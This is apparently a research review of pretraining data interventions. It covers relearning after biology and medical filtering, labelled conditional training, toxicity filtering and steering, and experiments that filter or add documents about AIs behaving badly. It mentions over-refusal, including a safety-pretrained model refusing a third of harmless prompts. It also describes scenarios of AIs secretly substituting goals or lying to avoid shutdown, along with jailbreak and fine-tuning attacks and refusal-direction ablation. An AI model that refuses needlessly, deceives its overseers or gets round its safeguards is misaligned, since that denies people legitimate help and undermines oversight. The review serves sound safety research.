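O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed biology, and the models improved but never caught up with the unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes this as a recovery that took up to 305 million tokens, and estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. But O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 305 million tokens, so the estimate covers only a partial recovery.

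Glarou and Jaggi seem to have found the opposite. They removed medical documents from a set of educational web pages, using a filter strict enough to catch 99 percent of the medical documents in a labelled test set, and trained models of four sizes on the rest. They then trained each model further on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of twenty research articles, and caught up in two or three parameter updates.

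The researchers tested whether actively suppressing medicine during pretraining would make it harder to learn later. Once every 50 steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed medical documents. This took about 2 percent more compute. They compared this method with token filtering and with RMU applied to the filtered model. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on a chosen topic. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

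| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made a large difference, and the difference grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining tokens. The researchers trained each model once and used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size, so the trend is only approximate. Suppression also did some unintended harm. At the largest size, it raised the loss on biology answers by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone.

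### What a hundred thousand tokens can teach

Two or three adjustments are very unlikely to teach a model medicine. Before the extra training, the filtered model's loss on PubMed papers was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, and it could have closed that gap by learning the style of medical papers. Much of a medical paper consists of section headings, citations, statistics and stock phrases. Both models had trained on web pages, so neither knew this style well, and both could probably have improved quickly at predicting it. But only the filtered model got the extra training, and the researchers compared it with an unfiltered model that had received none.

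Glarou and Jaggi provide the best evidence for this explanation. For their three smaller sizes, they also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions at the point where each model matched the unfiltered model's loss on papers. The table shows how much higher this loss was for the models with 521 million parameters than for the unfiltered one.

| Model | Medical answers, before extra training | Medical answers, once level on papers |
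|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filter | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filter, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filter with suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up on papers but was no better at medical answers. Its loss on medical, biology and general answers rose slightly, probably because the extra training had adapted it to long papers at the expense of short replies. That shift could mask a little medical learning, but hardly enough to close a gap of 1.37. RMU's added effect almost disappeared, as one would expect if RMU had only suppressed knowledge without removing it, and the model ended up close to where filtering alone had left it.

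The two experiments therefore conflict much less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues measured question answering, and Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models had not caught up on that kind of measure either.

Loss can also recover slowly after filtering, so the difference between measuring loss and measuring answers can't be the whole explanation. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without the biology articles, and it needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the loss of its unfiltered baseline. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model needed about 700 times fewer. This is probably because Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both training and testing. Their filtered model had already learned how encyclopedia articles are written, so it had to catch up by learning about biology. When they used RMU instead of filtering, the model needed only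 13 million tokens.

Other differences between the experiments may also matter. Medicine is a broad subject, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning common words and phrases, whereas the biothreat exam requires particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was also much stronger, with nearly seven times as many parameters as Glarou and Jaggi's largest and about 27 times as much training text, so their filtered models had more to catch up on. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that let each model catch up fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report results for only one learning rate, and a different one might have closed more of the gap.

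### Suppression is different from ignorance

The suppressed models took longer to catch up, but this doesn't mean they started with less medical knowledge. At 521 million parameters, the suppressed model's initial loss on PubMed papers was 11.1 higher than the unfiltered model's. Giving each of 50,000 possible tokens the same probability would produce a loss of only 10.8. If the vocabulary was about that size, the suppressed model did worse than random guessing, so it must have been systematically giving the right words low probability, which a lack of knowledge wouldn't explain.

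Starting so far behind explains some of the delay but probably not all of it. At a billion parameters, the model treated with RMU also started well behind, with a loss 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, yet it needed only 0.15 million tokens. Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they trained their medical models further, with loss falling almost at once for an RMU model and more gradually for filtered models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the baseline, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi do not settle whether suppression reduces the medical knowledge in the model or only organises it differently.

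### Filtered protein models

A protein language model reads proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports a matched experiment on such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The narrowest filter removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

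Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. It changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008. The broad filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrow one, but at 650 million parameters its effect was only about 1.6 times as large.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on viral proteins that the filter had removed. Models of every size caught up with the unfiltered baseline within 1.4 billion tokens, though they became slightly worse on other proteins. Even for the largest model, this training cost less than $80 in computing time. The researchers therefore call filtering moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the data and a modest budget. They trained each model only once, and they did not include the cost of finding and preparing the data.

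In the protein study, larger models took more training to restore. They learned more from each step, but filtering had put them further behind. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up. The two trends are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while the protein study used the same amount for every model size.

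Style probably does not explain the recovery here, since the models had always read proteins in the same format. The restored model had also evidently learned something it could use on a related task, predicting the effects of mutations. The researchers gave the restored and unfiltered models identical training on that task. On viral proteins it had not trained on, the restored model's correlation with laboratory results was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's. The correlation was 0.063 lower for a filtered model that had not been restored.

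Removed knowledge may still be harder to restore in text models than in protein models. Proteins in the same family are variations on a pattern, so training a model on some of them improves its predictions of the rest, but many facts in a virology exam have to be learned one at a time. The protein researchers also had the removed data, most of which is public, whereas suitable text on truly dangerous subjects may be scarce.

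How much of the removed knowledge appears to return depends on the choice of comparison. When the researchers trained a filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the equally trained models shrank by only about a fifth, from roughly 0.116 to 0.091. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would be easier to interpret if they had given the unfiltered model the same PubMed papers and reported how the gap changed.

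### What the speed of relearning can show

Relearning speed also depends on things other than knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Suppose the input is always 1 or −1, the right answer is the same as the input, and the model's output is *a* times the input. If *a* starts at 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct, even though the model started with no knowledge of the task.

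Rosati and colleagues experimented with the models released by O'Brien and colleagues. They could make a model learn faster or slower by rewriting its parameters in a form that left its answers unchanged. In a short training run, the unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent accuracy on the questions it was training on, and the strongly filtered model reached 58.5 percent. After its parameters were rewritten, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to relearning of its own.

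Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. On questions left out of the training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0 percent, six points below the unfiltered model. With only three runs per model, that gap could reflect either noise or missing knowledge. Their runs also lasted only 293 steps, compared with about 10,000 for O'Brien and colleagues. They do show that a difference in learning speed can't by itself measure a difference in knowledge. In another of their tests, on a very small language model, a control that had never learned the target task learned it in about 75 steps, while a model that had learned the task and then had it removed needed about 252.

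Recovery from general damage can also be mistaken for the return of removed knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on general questions was 26 percent after an unlearning method damaged it. Further training on the target topic raised accuracy on that topic by 17 points and general accuracy to 55 percent. The training had partly repaired the general damage, so much of the gain on the target topic was not returning knowledge. Researchers can detect this by testing retained knowledge before and after the extra training.

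A gap that lasts through long, well-tuned training is good evidence that the unfiltered model learned things from the removed text that are slow to relearn. O'Brien and colleagues' result is the most informative of those on text because the gap was in answers to questions and remained after training on the papers the questions came from. The filtered model may still have known some of those answers before that training.

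If later training quickly closes the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, filtering gives little protection on that measure against someone with suitable data. The quick recovery doesn't show that the filtered model already had the knowledge, because the model may have learned a style during the later training or been well prepared to learn the subject.

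## Removing flagged text or keeping it with a label

Filtering removes flagged text from the training data so that the model doesn't learn from it. In conditional training, the developer instead keeps that text and gives each passage a label, such as "good" or "bad". The model still learns from the bad passages, but as examples of bad text. Whoever runs the finished model sets the label to "good" when generating text.

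Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared labeling with deletion in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. To reduce toxic output (insults, threats and similar abuse), they split the training documents into sentences and scored each one with a small classifier. They put a "good" marker before every sentence that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others. They then trained the model in the usual way, to predict the markers as well as the words. When generating text, they started the model's output with the "good" marker.

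An ordinary model has to guess from the context what kind of sentence comes next. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose *Steerable by Design* extends the method to hundreds of labels, write this as a sum over the possible kinds of text. With two labels it is

P(next) = P(good) × P(next | good) + P(bad) × P(next | bad)

where every probability also depends on the preceding text. Suppose a hostile discussion makes a bad sentence 90 percent likely, and a particular insult has a probability of 20 percent in bad sentences and 0.1 percent in good ones. An ordinary model produces the insult about 18 percent of the time. Fixing the label at "good" reduces that to 0.1 percent, provided the model has learned to rely on the label.

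### Labels compared with deletion

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In separate experiments, they aimed to reduce toxic text, reduce personal information such as email addresses, and produce code that follows a style guide. For each aim, they compared an unfiltered baseline with a model trained on labelled text and one trained on filtered text. They filtered out the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to reach the same number of tokens.

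Labels reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They worked better than filtering on toxicity and personal information, while filtering worked better on code style. Filtering also reduced general ability more than labels did in two of the three experiments, judged by how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The same classifier labelled the training text and graded the output, so a model that was still toxic in ways the classifier missed would have scored well.

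Korbak and colleagues also had another model write prompts meant to provoke bad output, and used the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. The models trained on labelled or filtered text generally did best against these prompts, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

Labels worked better when they were used from the start of training. For personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), while the best model that used the text scores only in the second half of training scored 0.0018. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly found a benefit from introducing safety data at the beginning or a fifth of the way through.

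Developers can label text at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes putting each text's type, language, subject and source before the text to make training more efficient. A plain "good" or "bad" label probably wouldn't do this, because *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training when placed before the text.

### What toxicity filters take away

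In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that stricter filtering of toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at identifying it. They filtered a web collection at five toxicity thresholds, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and then gave every model the same further training for each test. The strictest filter, which kept 61 percent of the text, lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7 percent.

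The researchers note that the smaller amount of text may explain the loss in question answering. But a quality filter that kept only 46 percent of the text raised the same average by 0.7 percent, so the amount of text can't be the only factor. The models that were best at identifying toxicity were trained on text from which an inverse filter had removed the least toxic documents.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They trained two models on each mixture. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer.

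The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which means finding a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way as the model writes. Their theory is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A concept that is rare in training may overlap heavily with others, so suppressing it also disturbs those concepts. In a toy network, the overlap for rare sequences fell as the researchers added more of those sequences to the training data.

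The table shows average toxicity (from 0 to 100) on two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all of them.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
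| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. However, medium and strong steering also damage it more, so it is fairer to compare models with similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering. It is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The advantage is clearer with weak steering, where the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean one on both tests at nearly the same loss. Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training text.

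Li and colleagues also tested two older labelling methods, which mark each piece of text with its toxicity. Both did worse than the weakly steered 4chan model, scoring about 19 and 22 on ToxiGen and 28 to 30 on RealToxicityPrompts, and had a higher loss. Labelling is therefore not always the best way to use toxic text.

### Attacks on models trained on safe text

Producing less toxic text unprompted is different from refusing a harmful request. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then learned to refuse harmful requests in post-training, and nearly all attacks on them failed. Differences between the models appeared after the researchers trained them a little further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

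| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness labels | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text was easier to attack than the unfiltered baseline. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to unsafe text because its training data contained none. The filter was very broad, though, and also removed text with only mild problems. Confirming the five-point difference would also require repeated training runs.

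Their labels worked differently from Korbak and colleagues'. Their method inserted a warning marker at 5 percent of the positions in harmful passages and none in safe text. When the model wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. Using such labels only in post-training left the attack rate at about 30 percent. The 8 percent result combines the effect of labels in pretraining with that of the rewritten text and moral lessons, which had already reduced the rate to 20 percent.

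*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text before training made models much less toxic but can flatten sarcasm and emotion and make a model's writing more formulaic.

Some of the improvement Maini and colleagues found may also come from the model refusing too much. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the released model and found that it refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts. Different post-training reduced this to 17.3 percent, but more attacks then succeeded. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on 300 harmless prompts from another test.

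Minder and colleagues' own experiment is larger and better matched. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, 5.5 percent of which came from harmful documents. They left these documents in the filtered model's data but did not train it to predict them, so it received the same text in the same order as the baseline. They trained other models on the harmful documents with short comments inserted, in which an imagined assistant judged the preceding text against a written set of values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text.

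All the models trained on text with comments resisted attacks better than both the filtered model and the unfiltered baseline, even when the comments were added only at the end of pretraining. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, only the models trained with comments from the start improved, choosing the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the baseline. With smaller models and less text, the improvement was only about 2 points, so a small experiment would barely have detected it.

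One of the smaller experiments suggests that the harmful text itself helped the model follow the written values. When the researchers kept the comments but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents, it followed those values only about as well as the baseline.

### Knowledge or propensity

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filters can remove precise knowledge but not propensities, which would explain why filtering worked for biology but did so little here. A model that has learned general English can put together an insult but can't work out an obscure laboratory method.

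An experiment with image generators fits this explanation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes models trained on collections from which a filter had removed every image it flagged as unsafe. Between 13 and 23 percent of their output was still unsafe. Three other classifiers unanimously flagged only 0.1 percent of the training images as unsafe, which is far too few to explain the result, according to the paper. The models may have combined harmless elements into unsafe pictures.

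Longpre and colleagues found that their filtered models produced less toxic text, as did Korbak and colleagues, so the hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering has no effect on propensities. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that filtering changes what a model does by default but doesn't reliably make it behave well when someone provokes or attacks it.

Rathi and Radford gave the models in their medical experiment refusal training, which they repeated with three random seeds. Afterward, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline.

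Rathi and Radford attribute this to how familiar the words were to the model. A model trained with token removal has hardly seen medical words, so it can learn to refuse whenever unfamiliar words appear. That doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. Familiarity would also explain why the document-filtered model struggled to tell health questions from ordinary ones, since its training text still contained many scattered medical words.

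Their result is therefore compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. Filtering removed knowledge, and later training taught the behaviour. A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could also distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as one using the baseline's, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

If the explanation is right, however, the model may have learned to refuse anything unfamiliar, including harmless questions about an obscure craft or a rare language. Ordinary requests are a poor test of this, so researchers could instead ask the model about a harmless subject that they had also removed from its training text.

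### The objection that the knowledge stays

The main objection to labels is that the model still learns everything in the flagged text. Someone who has the parameters can set the label to "bad" or train the model to ignore it. A label on instructions for making a weapon might even help an attacker find the useful material. Minder and colleagues raise a related worry that a model that clearly represents harmful behaviour internally may be easier to manipulate. When they disabled the internal direction associated with refusal, resistance to attacks collapsed in all their models, and the models trained on comments lost the most resistance.

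The objection arguably matters less for conduct than for dangerous facts. A model can still insult people if insults are deleted from its training text, so keeping them gives an attacker little new ability. A model that moderates online discussions also needs to recognize insults.

A company running the model on its own servers can also control the label. But in Korbak and colleagues' design, the label and the user's words are part of the same text, so a user can write a prompt that works against the label. Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model in which a separate network reads the labels. The main network uses the separate network's output to predict text but can't change that output. They derived 844 labels automatically from the internal features of another model and attached them to passages of about 256 tokens.

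The researchers tested this design by comparing a 412-million-parameter version with an ordinary model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data. They steered both models towards a chosen concept and then attacked them with prompts designed to make them drop it. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared, the model with separate labels scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after the attacks, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This shows that labels can help a model resist hostile prompts, but the experiment didn't test whether they prevent harm better than deletion, because the concepts were not specifically about safety and there was no filtered model.

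Attacks that alter the model's internal activity weakened the separate channel about as much as they weakened ordinary steering, so the channel gives little protection against someone who can make such changes. It also takes a lot of compute. Castillo and colleagues repeated a small labelled collection about ten times, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining, while O'Brien and colleagues' filter took less than 1 percent of pretraining compute.

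Further training can also weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, and the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. The comments in pretraining gave no clear protection. Maini and colleagues, in contrast, found that protection lasted through mathematics training, perhaps because the models or the extra training differed. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2 percent. A careful developer can easily add these examples, but an attacker would leave them out.

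### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues' method falls between removing flagged text and keeping it with a label, because it confines the target topic to a removable part of the network. In their experiment with Spanish stories, each layer had 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 2,048 units in its other main component. They reserved one of the heads and 64 of the units in each layer as the removable part.

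They then sort the training text into three groups. On text the classifier confidently flags, the model predicts with the whole network, but training updates only the reserved parameters. On text the classifier confidently rates harmless, they switch off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. On everything else, the model trains normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

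Unlabelled text on the topic also mostly changes the reserved parameters, so the method tolerates missed documents better than filtering does. On Wikipedia, the method gave a higher loss on biology than either of two filters when loss on other subjects was equal, though general learning was slightly slower.

The deletion also lasted about as well as filtering. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered baseline's loss, the same as the model trained with the stricter filter and slightly more than the one trained with the weaker filter. If the deleted knowledge came back quickly, the method would offer little over ordinary suppression.

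Shilov and colleagues tested their method only on small models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related method to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it adds removable parts to models that have already finished pretraining. So it can't show whether Shilov and colleagues' method would confine what a model of that size learns from its pretraining text.

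The method would also make it easier to offer trusted users a specialist model, because the developer could keep a copy with the reserved part intact. However, it suits a topic better than a habit such as flattering the user, which might draw on knowledge throughout the network.

### Choosing by aim

If the aim is to keep the model from learning what the flagged text contains, developers should delete that text, preferably token by token if the classifier is accurate enough. Confining the knowledge to removable parameters is worth trying when the classifier is likely to miss a lot of the text, or when some users need the knowledge. Labels are the wrong choice for this aim because the model is meant to learn the content of labeled text.

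To get good conduct from a model, it is better to keep most of the flagged text, with labels or comments added from early in pretraining, and then train the assistant to behave consistently with them. Deleting text can still make sense when the facts in it are dangerous in themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests a similar mixture of more examples of good behaviour, added context for bad examples and selective filtering of harmful content.

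A model that has to recognise bad text, as a moderator does, needs plenty of examples of it. The exception is a model that only has to notice a whole topic and refuse it, because token removal may make that easier. Token removal would not be enough for a model that has to refuse one kind of medical question and answer another, because Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at telling branches of medicine apart.

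These aims can conflict over a single document, such as a forum post that combines abuse with instructions for making a poison. A developer who plans to release a model's parameters should remove the instructions from the training text, even if the model then becomes slightly worse at recognising such posts. Later training can improve recognition, but the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

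## Removing or adding text about AI systems

The text used to pretrain language models contains a lot about AI, including novels about murderous computers, news reports and research on how AI systems might deceive their makers. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model will tend to misbehave when told that it is an AI if most of what its training text says about AIs describes them misbehaving. Misaligned behaviour means acting against the wishes of the people responsible for the system, for example by lying to avoid a shutdown.

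If a text begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a chance to escape human control, a base model has to predict what such a character would do. The model draws on a mixture of good and bad behaviour, which *Alignment Pretraining* calls its alignment prior. Misbehaviour could also have other causes. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results, may reward cheating, and more power would help a system pursue almost any goal. If those causes matter most, changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data will do little.

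### Four versions of the training text

A team led by the non-profit Geodesic Research compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered baseline trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. For the filtered model, a blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining text and 7.88 percent of the midtraining text for removal. The other two models trained on the full text plus synthetic documents about AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

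To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published work about AI risk. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 questions, and a textbook was the source for the other 1,503.

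For each article-based question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the good action, and about as many in which it chooses the bad one. The documents included research papers, news stories and film summaries, and they explained the AI's reasons. The researchers had none written for the textbook questions, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

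They also added the documents at different stages. Some models got them throughout training (about 5.5 billion tokens), others only in midtraining (about 500 million), and others in a short extra stage after midtraining (also about 500 million). The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last two columns, all the models had the same post-training, and the prompt tells them to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant.

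| Training text | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Bad-AI documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
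| Good-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Good-AI documents after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding good-AI documents lowered it much further. Adding bad-AI documents throughout training raised it by only six points on the article questions and had no real effect on the textbook questions. Adding a tenth as many tokens of them near the end of training, however, had a large effect on both.

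Post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered model and the baseline to six to eight points. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout ended up better behaved than both. The researchers suggest that knowledge of bad behaviour made it easier to train away, which is also how Li and colleagues explained the success of adding 4chan text. But the models trained on the same kind of documents late in training ended up worse behaved than the baseline. The researchers could not explain this, or why the model trained on these documents throughout became much better behaved in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when their share of its training text had not changed.

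When a model is trained on documents about bad AIs, and what training follows, can affect its behavior more than the number of documents. The hypothesis that more of these documents make a model behave worse is therefore too simple.

### What a rate of 45 percent means

Guessing between two options gives a misalignment rate of 50 percent, so the baseline's 45 percent shows a slight preference for the aligned action. The model trained on bad-AI documents throughout scored 51 percent, about the same as guessing. Only the models trained on those documents late clearly preferred misaligned actions. The filtered model chose the aligned action more reliably than the baseline did, but that doesn't mean the baseline is inclined to misbehave.

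Some of the gap may come from the baseline's habit of choosing an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option gets a rate of exactly 50 percent. If a share b of a model's answers depends only on position, and it chooses the misaligned action in a share m of the rest, then

observed rate = 0.5 × b + m × (1 − b)

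The baseline had the largest position bias of the base models, but this bias probably explains only a small part of the gap. If the baseline's m were the same as the filtered model's observed rate of 30.9 percent, b would have to be 0.72 to produce the observed 44.7 percent, and the baseline would favour one position 86 percent of the time. The researchers report that this figure was between 40 and 60 percent for most of their prompts.

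A comparison of prompts, which the study tabulates but does not discuss, provides better evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers tested the post-trained models once with only the instructions for answering and once with the added statement "You are an AI assistant."

| Model and questions | Instructions only | Told it is an AI assistant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, articles | 34.9% | 41.0% | +6.1 |
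| Filtered, articles | 30.8% | 31.4% | +0.6 |
| Unfiltered, textbook | 29.2% | 38.8% | +9.6 |
| Filtered, textbook | 24.6% | 25.7% | +1.1 |

Labelling the model an AI assistant made the baseline's choices noticeably worse and hardly affected the filtered model's. This is what one would expect if the removed text had taught the baseline to associate AI with bad behaviour. A general difference in ability or exam technique would not obviously depend on the label. However, this compares only one pair of models, and many of the questions are clearly about an AI even without the label.

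The very low rates of the models trained on good-AI documents are harder to interpret, because these models may have learned to recognise the wording of the right answer. In the study's printed examples, the aligned option often has the AI report something to humans "even though" this has a downside, while the misaligned option often gives an excuse beginning with "since". The textbook questions do not rule this out, because Claude wrote them in the same style. The researchers could check by showing the models the options without the situation, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

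The researchers checked that the questions have clear answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, and 99 percent of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. A few labels are still debatable. In one question, obeying an instruction to keep the system prompt confidential counts as misaligned. More importantly, a model that can identify the good answer may still act differently when carrying out a real task. The researchers describe their questions as simplistic for this reason, and say that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

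### What the filter removed

The blocklist removed any document containing one of 221 terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI", "large language models" and "transformer". It also removed any document that mentioned an intelligent entity, such as a robot, and contained one of 336 other terms, such as "dangerous", "kills" or "goals". The two terms did not have to be close together. Most of the removed documents fell under this second rule.

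The researchers deliberately targeted other hostile non-human characters as well. One removed document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course but includes a guest's prediction that humans would always be at war with an equally intelligent species. Another reports on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The list was also case-insensitive, so it presumably removed pages about electrical transformers.

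The filtered model therefore lost frightening stories about AI, neutral and technical writing about AI, and a lot of unrelated text. Any of these losses could have contributed to the 14-point drop. To test whether negative portrayals were responsible, the researchers would have to remove only those from one model's training text and an equal amount of neutral writing about AI from another's.

The age of the text also limits the result. The pretraining text came from DCLM, a collection of web pages that Common Crawl gathered before 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so these pages contain very little about the chatbots people use today. The midtraining text may include some newer pages, but it was only a tenth as large. The filter mostly removed science fiction, journalism and research from before ordinary people had talked to a capable AI. Today's web also contains millions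 of accounts of real assistants behaving well or badly, and this experiment doesn't show what removing those would do.

The design has the weaknesses of most matched pairs. The researchers trained each model once, and their error bars show only how much the rate varied across eight ways of presenting the questions, so the variation between identical training runs is unknown. A difference of 14 or 18 points is probably too large to be chance, but the six-point rise from adding bad-AI documents throughout training could be. The researchers put the cost of a model at about $35,000, so repeating the main pair would cost about $70,000. The filtered model was also trained twice on some of its remaining text to make up for the removed documents. This repetition seems unlikely to have improved its behaviour, but nobody can be sure without a control that removes documents at random.

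### What the filtered model still knew about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* says that its filter removed most discussion of AI while preserving basic knowledge of it, but reports no test of this in the main text or appendices. The researchers did not ask the models factual questions about AI or ask them to describe themselves. The experiment therefore shows that removing text about AI changed the model's choices, but it does not show how much knowledge of AI the model lost.

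The general exams don't show whether the filtered model lost knowledge of machine learning. After post-training, it and the baseline both scored 53 percent on MMLU, but only 112 of that exam's 14,042 questions are about machine learning, so even a large loss would not show in the overall score.

The questions about misalignment also don't require much knowledge of AI. A model with no such knowledge could often choose the aligned action by predicting what an honest employee would do. Filtering may even have helped because the model, without stories about how AIs behave, relied on text about people instead.

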